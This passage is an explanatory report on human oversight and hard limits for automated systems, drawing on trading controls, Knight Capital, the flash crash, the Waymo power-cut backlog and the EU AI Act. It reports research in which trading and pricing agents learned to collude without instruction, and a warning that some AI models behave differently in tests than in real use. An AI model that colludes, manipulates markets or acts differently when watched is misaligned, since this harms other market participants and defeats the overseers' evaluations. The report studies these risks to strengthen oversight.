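The last term, the covariance, is positive when the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The system gets 0.2% of the easy cases and 1.8% of the hard ones wrong, and the reviewer misses 10% of the errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones. Multiplying the average error rate of 1% by the average miss rate of 30% gives three uncaught errors per 1,000 actions. The actual number is 4.6, because most of the system's errors are in the hard cases, where the reviewer misses more. The reviewer therefore catches 54% of the system's errors, rather than the 70% implied by the average miss rate.

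How a company organises a review can make this worse. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's answer first is no longer independent of it. In one experiment Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Ghanem recommends asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's, a method that reduced over-reliance in experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. This takes longer because reviewers have to do the work themselves, so it suits a few important decisions better than 500 approvals a day.

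### Blame without control

A human check that can't improve the outcome may still do harm by making a system look safer than it is. Ben Green (2022) studied 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy. Green proposes that agencies first be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The burden of proof belongs with the agency because it can run tests that the people affected by its decisions can't.

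Another harm is that the nearest human operator may take the blame for an automated system's failure, even though they had little power to prevent it. This protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The Tempe driver only partly fits this description. She was the only person to face criminal charges, although Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, removed the second crew member and neglected to check on its drivers. But she could have prevented the crash, and she was breaking a rule meant to prevent such crashes. A driver who had to confirm emergency braking in half a second would fit the description much more clearly, as would an air-defence operator with seconds to question a computer's mistaken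 identification.

### What to check before relying on a supervisor

An assessor can test each condition separately. The table compares a driver who must confirm emergency braking with a loan officer who reviews an automated refusal.

| Condition | How to check it | Driver confirming emergency braking | Loan officer reviewing a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Measure how long people take to notice, decide and act, and compare this with the time before the harm | About a second, which is too short | Hours or days |
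| Independent information | Find out what the supervisor can see besides the system's conclusion | The road, if the driver is already watching it | The applicant's documents and explanation |
| Skill | Test the supervisor on the task without the system's help | Good at first, but fades without practice | Good, if officers still decide some cases alone |
| Attention | Plant known errors and count how many the supervisor catches | Poor after long uneventful drives | Depends on the number of cases per day |
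| Authority | Check whether the supervisor can overrule the system, and what happens to those who do | Full, but too late to matter | Full, if the bank doesn't penalise officers for overruling the model |

Planted errors give a direct but rough estimate of the catch rate. If a reviewer catches 35 out of 50, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The planted errors should also resemble the system's own. Ghanem suggests dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's errors by their miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A result of 2 would mean the reviewer misses the system's errors twice as often, so a test with other errors would overstate how well the review works.

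The planted errors may also help keep the reviewer alert. In the 1993 experiment, people watched more closely when the automation's reliability varied, and reviewers who expect to find errors have a reason to keep looking. The company must automatically remove any planted errors the reviewer lets through so that they never take effect.

After a failed test, the company can sometimes fix the weak condition instead of letting the system run unsupervised. It might give reviewers fewer cases or hold a payment for an hour. No such change can give a driver more time before a collision. For decisions that are too fast for anyone to approve, Ghanem would have an accountable person define in advance which reversible actions the software may take and review those actions afterwards. Emergency braking can't be reversed the way a block on a suspicious login can, but braking for a false alarm usually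 does less harm than hitting a pedestrian.

### What European law requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

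The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

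Article 14 requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule may not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities if it is disproportionate under the law.

These provisions cover information, skill and authority fairly well but are weaker on attention. Article 14's stated aim is effective oversight, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that being aware of automation bias doesn't ensure that a person resists it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, argues that by focusing on developers the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer who gives one person 500 approvals a day may cause more of the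 bias than the system's developer does.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

The requirement will have little direct effect on taxis, weapons or trading software. *Article 2* of the Act leaves several kinds of product, including cars, mainly to their own safety laws. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that systems designed exclusively for military use are exempt. Share trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

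## Setting limits that work without a person: trading systems

The rules for automated share trading take into account that nobody can approve an order in a few millionths of a second. Much of the supervision happens beforehand, when people set *hard limits*. A hard limit is a bound, such as a maximum order size, that a separate system enforces and the trading system can't exceed. People can take days to choose each limit, and a computer then applies it to every order.

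### The case for fast trading

In *high-frequency trading*, software sends, changes and cancels orders within tiny fractions of a second. Much of this is market making. The software might offer to buy a share at $19.99 and sell it at $20.01, earning the 2-cent difference, called the *spread*, each time it does both. Anyone who wants to trade immediately pays for the spread, so a narrower one makes investing cheaper. Investors also want *liquidity*, the ability to trade a lot of shares without moving the price much.

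In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began publishing its best prices automatically, which made algorithmic trading easier. The change reached some shares earlier than others, and Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used the staggered dates to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading. They reported in 2011 that it had narrowed bid-ask spreads, mainly for shares in large companies. They left open whether it would help as much in a turbulent or falling market.

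In 2012 a Canadian regulator began charging firms for each message they sent to an exchange. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that high-frequency quoting fell by about 30% and spreads rose by about 9%.

Critics object mainly to the races to take offers at outdated prices. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in these races in the world's stock markets, and that ending them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. One proposed remedy is to replace continuous trading with very frequent auctions, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier gives no advantage.

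Both sides can be right, because they make different comparisons. Hendershott and colleagues compared markets with more and less algorithmic trading, while Aquilina and colleagues compared today's market with one where algorithms still trade but don't race. Neither comparison supports having a person approve each order, and even an auction every tenth of a second would leave no time for that.

### One order on its way to the exchange

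Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 50,000 shares at about $20 each, a $1 million order. The broker's program splits this "parent" order into 500 "child" orders of 100 shares to avoid pushing up the price. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, lists the automatic checks that the orders must pass.

Some checks apply to individual orders. Limits on value and volume catch typing errors, such as 5,000,000 instead of 50,000. A price collar blocks an offer to pay $200 for a $20 share. Other checks apply to totals. A credit limit caps what the fund can owe the broker, and a capital limit caps what the broker itself has at risk. A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the program can send. A throttle disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times.

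Each check simply compares numbers, so it hardly delays the order. If something still goes wrong, the firm can use a *kill switch*, which under RTS 6 must be able to immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. The switch doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever its software has bought.

| Control | What it catches | Who sets it | Who can change or override it |
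|---|---|---|---|
| Price, value, volume and message limits | Mistyped orders and runaway programs | Trading, risk and compliance staff together | Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change |
| Throttle on repeated trades | A strategy stuck in a loop | Trading, risk and compliance staff together | A designated employee restarts the strategy |
| Client's credit limit | A client that trades more than it can pay for | The broker | Only the broker |
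| Firm's own capital limit | Positions too large for the firm to bear | The firm, according to its capital and appetite for risk | A designated person can let a single trade through in exceptional cases, after the risk team has checked it |
| Kill switch | Faults that the limits miss | The firm | Compliance staff must have access to it or be able to reach someone who does |

The exception for a single trade also applies to the order limits. Much of the detail on who sets the limits comes from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks, which only warn the trader. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders also mustn't get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

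In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic countries. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up with 711 warnings without scrolling through all of them. A soft block, which a user can dismiss, depends on someone reading it, so it can fail in the same way as asking a person for 500 approvals a day.

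Limits should be separate from the trading program because a fault in the program could otherwise disable them. The trader should not be able to change them either, since someone who profits from trading more has a reason to raise them. RTS 6 therefore requires a client's orders to pass through the broker's own controls, even if the client has similar ones.

ESMA recommends writing hard limits into the algorithm's code where possible. This is a useful extra check, but a limit that exists only inside the program can fail when the program fails, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012.

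### What the law requires

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with a clearly wrong price or size, and duplicates. Each broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

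The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of the limits. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception. A broker may hand over some legal compliance checks to a client that is also a broker, if the client is better placed to make them and isn't trading for its own account. The exception doesn't cover the financial limits.

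RTS 6 is more specific about methods. Before a firm switches on new trading software, a person must authorise it and the firm must limit how much it can trade. While the software runs, the trader and an independent risk team must both monitor it, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also test each year whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. But neither RTS 6 nor the American rule sets the size of the limits. This flexibility makes sense because a market maker and a pension fund's broker need different limits, though it also lets a firm choose one too high to be of much use.

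Regulators have recently focused on how well firms apply these rules. The FCA's August 2025 review of trading firms introduced no new requirements, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. The law firm CMS reports in *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* that most firms understood their obligations, but their compliance varied significantly.

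ESMA's briefing of February 2026 isn't binding either, but it does address AI, which some firms now use to generate the signals their trading software acts on. ESMA expects firms to consider those signals when they set limits, and suggests retesting an algorithm after retraining any machine-learning part of it. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

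In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing a different rule, which is meant to prevent trades at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) lists no changes to Rule 15c3-5 except the removal of references to the rule that would be abolished. The changes could come in early 2027, according to Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026).

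### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The SEC order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders and send the pieces to exchanges. The router contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had traded all the shares in a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

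In July 2012 Knight updated its router to support a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight's technicians installed the code in stages, starting on 27 July, but missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

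After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent order after order because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but could not send that information to the router.

Knight's senior staff could see a large position building when the market opened. The account that held it had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so staff had to know it already. The screen also gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from.

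Knight's technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, which it would have to buy back.

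The day after the accident, Knight announced a loss of about $440 million. Fourteen months later, the SEC put the loss from the same unwanted positions at more than $460 million. Knight's figure was an early estimate, which probably explains the gap, so the SEC's is the better one to use. Many accounts still use Knight's, including the Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI*. Better controls would have caught the fault before the market opened or stopped the trading soon afterwards, although that paper blames the loss on "one line of code".

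### The limit that would have stopped it

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had connected the $2 million limit, it would have stopped the router in about a second at that rate. The positions probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average rate the limit would have stopped the router in less than ten seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so a $2 million position might have cost it about $140,000.

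Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have worked even sooner, because it could have blocked the first child order that took the total above what the customer wanted. ESMA now expects firms to make this check, specifically to prevent loops.

Limits on individual orders would have helped much less. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so almost any size limit would have allowed it. Knight's price limit blocked orders more than 9.5% worse than the best market price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Most of the stocks' prices didn't move that far anyway.

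A kill switch works only as fast as the person using it. If Knight had received an alert after five seconds and someone had stopped the router two minutes later, Knight would have built up about $300 million of unwanted positions at the average rate and lost about $20 million. That is much less than the $460 million it actually lost, but still far more than $140,000. Staff might also have taken longer than two minutes, since they had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

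One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit and loss, but Knight hadn't given the router anything similar.

Nobody could have approved 4 million trades in 45 minutes, but people had time to prevent the accident in the days before. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have identified the missed server. There were only eight servers, so a second technician could easily have checked them.

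### Why trading suits independence, and where it doesn't

A trading error usually costs money, which a firm can repay, but the people who lose money don't always get it back. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so some investors with no connection to Knight paid more or received less than they otherwise would have. Others got better prices and had no obligation to share their gains.

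It also helps that stopping a trading system is usually safe. A blocked order normally means a missed trade, and a firm can sell shares its software bought by mistake if it can find a buyer. Knight had to close its positions at a heavy loss, and exchanges cancelled the trades in only six of the stocks. When many firms try to sell at once, as in the flash crash of May 2010, one firm's limits can't bring back the missing buyers, so exchanges also have circuit breakers that pause the whole market.

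Stopping a trading program can also create risk. Suppose a program buys a share on one exchange to sell it immediately on another. If a limit stops the program between the two trades, the firm is left with a share whose price may fall. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining positions after a shutdown.

Trading also suits hard limits because a computer can count shares, dollars and messages without judging what they mean. Market manipulation is harder to catch with numerical limits. In *spoofing*, for example, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to give others a false idea of demand, and every order could be within the limits. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has reproduced spoofing in simulated markets. According to the Future of Life Institute, he worries that trading agents could learn to manipulate prices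 without anyone programming them to. RTS 6 deals with manipulation through later review. Surveillance software flags suspicious patterns by the next trading day, and staff investigate the alerts.

Finally, a trading firm usually loses its own money before anyone else's, so it has a strong reason to choose sensible limits, but that wasn't enough for Knight. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks accidentally traded using test data. Knight fixed that problem but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

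The incentive also weakens once a loss exceeds the firm's capital. If a firm with $400 million of capital loses $1 billion, its lenders and trading partners may bear the other $600 million, even though the firm would have kept the profit if the trades had gone well. Knight came close to this and needed a $400 million rescue within days. The law should require limits at firms that could lose more than their capital, because other people bear part of the risk.

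SEC Rule 15c3-5 already required those limits when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first case under the rule. Knight could have tested its controls better by making a copy of the router send too many orders outside the real market and checking whether anything stopped it.

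## Checking whether many systems could fail together

Knight Capital's accident began with one server at one firm, but many systems can also go wrong at the same time for the same reason, which is called a *correlated failure*. A system that passes every test when tested alone can therefore still be unsafe when many are in use.

Suppose a city has 1,000 autonomous systems, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 systems fail each day, and fewer than 20 fail on more than 99 days in 100. Now suppose the systems fail only because of one fault that they all share. Then all 1,000 fail together on 1% of days, and none fail on the other days. The average is still 10 failures a day, and each system's own record looks the same. But a repair team that can handle 20 failures a day, which would almost always be enough if failures were independent, would sometimes face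 1,000 at once.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If n systems each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

If failures are independent, the daily number of failures typically differs from the average of 10 by about 3 (the standard deviation). A correlation of only 0.01 between systems raises the standard deviation to about 10, though nobody would notice a correlation that weak by comparing two systems. If one shared fault causes all the failures, the standard deviation is about 100.

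Correlation also makes a trial less informative. In a 30-day trial of all 1,000 systems, independent failures would show up about 300 times, but a shared fault would have a 74% chance of not appearing. The operator could then report 30,000 days of use without a failure, but would have only 30 days of evidence about the shared fault.

Systems can fail together without sharing a bug, either because they all respond in the same way to one event or because they respond to each other.

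### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the crash that September.

According to the report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. These contracts track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

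High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. They rarely keep large positions for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. They also traded rapidly with each other. In one 14-second period they accounted for about half of all trading, more than 27,000 contracts, but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

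The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

But many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after large price movements so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. For some sell orders, the only offers left were token ones that market makers had posted at absurdly low prices, so a few well-known companies' shares traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

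Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared trading records from that day with those from the previous three days. They found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their behaviour when prices fell. Their programs were apparently working normally, but they normally held only small positions for short periods, so they couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Testing each program alone for malfunctions would therefore have missed the problem.

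The fund could have limited the damage by giving its program a minimum price, but it wasn't the only seller. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the same futures market that day, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

### How circuit breakers work

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but prices didn't fall far enough to trigger them. Regulators have since tightened them and added limits for individual shares.

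| Rule | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on one share | The price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | A five-minute pause in that share |
| Market-wide, level 1 | The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute pause in all shares |
| Market-wide, level 2 | The index falls 13% | Another 15-minute pause |
| Market-wide, level 3 | The index falls 20% | The market closes for the day |

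The price band for a share is centered on its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies it extends 5% on either side, and further near the close. The first two market-wide levels don't trigger a pause after 3:25 p.m. No one has to approve these pauses, but they give people time to find out what has happened.

The market-wide rule paused trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. It is hard to know how far prices would have fallen without the pauses, but it is clearer that pauses can do harm. On 24 August 2015, the limits on individual securities caused 1,278 pauses. Many affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Dealers normally buy a fund when it becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, but they couldn't do this reliably while trading in the fund or its shares kept stopping.

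China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four days. On the fourth day, shares fell 5% soon after the opening, which triggered a 15-minute pause. Within a couple of minutes of restarting, they were down 7%, and the market closed for the day. One likely reason is that investors rushed to sell before prices reached the second threshold. China's thresholds were low and close together, so this is stronger evidence against that design than against circuit breakers in general.

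### Trading programs that learn to collude

Programs can also harm a market without causing a crash. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, studies one way this could happen in a simulated market. A few traders know something about an asset's true value, others trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. An informed trader who buys a lot pushes the price up towards the true value and earns less on each share. The informed traders would therefore earn more in total if they all traded cautiously, but each would gain by secretly trading more.

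The informed traders were programs that used *Q-learning*, which means they estimated how profitable each action was in each situation, tried actions, and updated the estimates from the results. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. Prices became less accurate as a result.

Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms. In the first, the programs learned to punish each other. They couldn't see each other's orders, but an unusual price suggested that one of them had traded too much. They all then traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profits and made cheating unattractive. This worked only when there was little random trading, because random trades make it harder to tell from the price whether a program has traded too much.

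The second mechanism comes from a flaw in learning. When a large trade loses money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate for large trades and stops making them, so it never finds out that they pay on average. A lucky result misleads it only briefly, because it keeps making large trades and corrects its estimate. When all the programs share this bias, they all end up trading cautiously without any threat of punishment. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, but here there isn't even a tacit one.

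Real trading programs may differ from these, so the results may not apply to them. Q-learning is a simple method that may need an enormous number of rounds, and real markets change in the meantime. The program's design also matters. In simulated competition between sellers, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when programs also calculated what the prices they hadn't chosen would have earned. This calculation removes much of the bias behind the second mechanism.

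Other experiments support this result. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo found that simulated market makers using Q-learning also charged more than the competitive price. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on the language model GPT-4 set prices. These agents didn't need long training in the market, and they also settled on high prices. Seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high the prices were.

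Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in the stations' pricing patterns, and petrol stations face far fewer competitors than most traders. Collusion between AI traders is therefore plausible, especially in markets with few participants, but simulations can't show how common it would be.

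### The Bank of England on AI trading agents

Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that AI could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated". The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* describes a talk in which Hall explained that human traders disagree about when to sell because each looks at only part of the available information and interprets it differently. He said that more capable AI traders with fewer such constraints might all reach the same conclusion.

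Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech on 11 November 2026. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's (2026) *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. She said the Bank was exploring whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a crash. The Bank is also running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

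If AI agents did much of the buying and a regulator used such a switch to stop only them, the remaining sellers would find even fewer buyers, as they did when firms paused their own systems in 2010. Pausing the whole market avoids this because it stops the sellers too, and nobody has to work out which orders came from AI. But it also stops investors who had nothing to do with the fault from trading, including those who urgently need cash.

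In its latest assessment, from its meeting on 19 November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions still appeared limited (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). A survey by the Bank and the FCA supports this. In October, 46% of respondents reported using agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

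The committee also judged that agents could destabilise the system even if each did what its user intended. Suppose millions of savers tell their agents to move their money if their bank looks unsafe. One alarming report could then empty the bank in minutes. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and agents would leave even less time to respond.

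The committee said that firms' own controls would have to evolve and that the authorities should assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate. It didn't announce a market-wide kill switch or any other new rule for trading agents. This approach seems reasonable while few agents trade independently, provided that the authorities test the system-wide safeguards before many more do.

### The San Francisco power cut

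The same problem can affect cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's taxis are designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening and restarted it the next day.

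Remote help can run out quickly. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car needs help once every four hours, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The fleet makes about three requests a minute, which ten assistants can easily handle. If a power cut made each car ask for help every five minutes, the fleet would make 160 requests a minute. The ten assistants could answer only ten of those, so each car would get help about once every 80 minutes.

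Stopping to ask for approval is usually safe for one self-driving car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block buses and ambulances. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help. This reduced prior approval because waiting for it was contributing to the blockages. The change leaves a different risk, that a mistake in the new instructions could affect every car.

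### Reducing the risk, and what it costs

One remedy is to use several suppliers. Suppose four suppliers each provide 250 of the 1,000 systems, and each supplier's systems share a fault that occurs independently of the others on 1% of days. The chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, but the chance that at least 250 fail rises from 1% to about 4%. Using several suppliers therefore replaces rare large failures with more frequent small ones, which is worthwhile if the city can cope with 250 failures but not with 1,000. It also costs more to test and maintain four systems, and the fourth-best may be much less safe than the best.

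Systems from different suppliers can still share faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software for the same task, then tested the programs on a million cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. AI models have a similar problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

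Different systems may also rely on the same supplier. The Bank of England pointed to recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft, each of which could disrupt many firms at once. From March 2027, British regulators will require financial firms to report their important outside suppliers, which should make these dependencies easier to find. An assessor should ask operators for the same information, including which AI model, cloud service and map data each system uses.

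Operators can also stagger updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those computers first and waited two hours, only about 85,000 would probably have crashed.

The delay is risky when the update fixes a security flaw. Attackers can study a published fix to discover the flaw, as Breeden warned, and then attack systems that don't have the fix yet. An operator might reasonably wait a week to spread a new feature but only an hour to spread an urgent fix. Staggering also means running old and new versions together, so someone must check that no system has been left behind, as one of Knight Capital's servers was. And staggering catches only faults that appear during the wait, so it could miss a fault in a car's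 software that appears only in a big power cut, which might not happen for months.

An operator can pause a whole fleet of driverless cars, much as an exchange halts trading, but the cars need somewhere to stop. A taxi company should therefore plan where its cars would park and how it would collect them, as well as how to switch them off. During the pause, passengers would lose a service that some may depend on. Pausing autonomous weapons could expose the people they protect, and weapons that react to each other could escalate a conflict before anyone paused them.

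Stress tests can reveal some of these problems in advance. A taxi company could simulate a city-wide power cut and count the requests for help. A regulator could give many trading agents the same bad news in a simulated market, then repeat the test with agents built on different models to see whether diversity helps. These tests take staff time and computing power, and firms may have to share details of their systems with a regulator. They also cover only the events someone thought to include. Breeden noted evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

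A test is useful only if the operator acts on the result. In the example of the 800 taxis, answering every request in time would take at least 160 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Teaching the cars to cross dark junctions without help would cost less, but the company would then need evidence that they do it at least as safely as people.

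## Comparing the system with human performance: driverless cars

Removing the driver from a taxi makes sense only if the car crashes less often without one. The ideal test would run the same software on the same streets with and without a safety driver. Researchers usually compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers instead, because most passengers would otherwise travel in a car driven by a person. They use a *human benchmark*, the accident rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions.

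### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives these results:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or was seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 55 |
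| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 841 |

At the benchmark rate, people driving the same distance would have had about 57 crashes with a serious injury or death (0.21 × 271.3). Waymo had about 3 (0.01 × 271.3). The difference is 54 rather than 55 only because the published rates are rounded.

Three serious crashes is a small count, and it could be low by luck. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. Three more serious crashes would have lowered the estimate from 95% to 89%.

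These figures include crashes that other people caused. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with a benchmark of 169, probably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

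### How to build the benchmark

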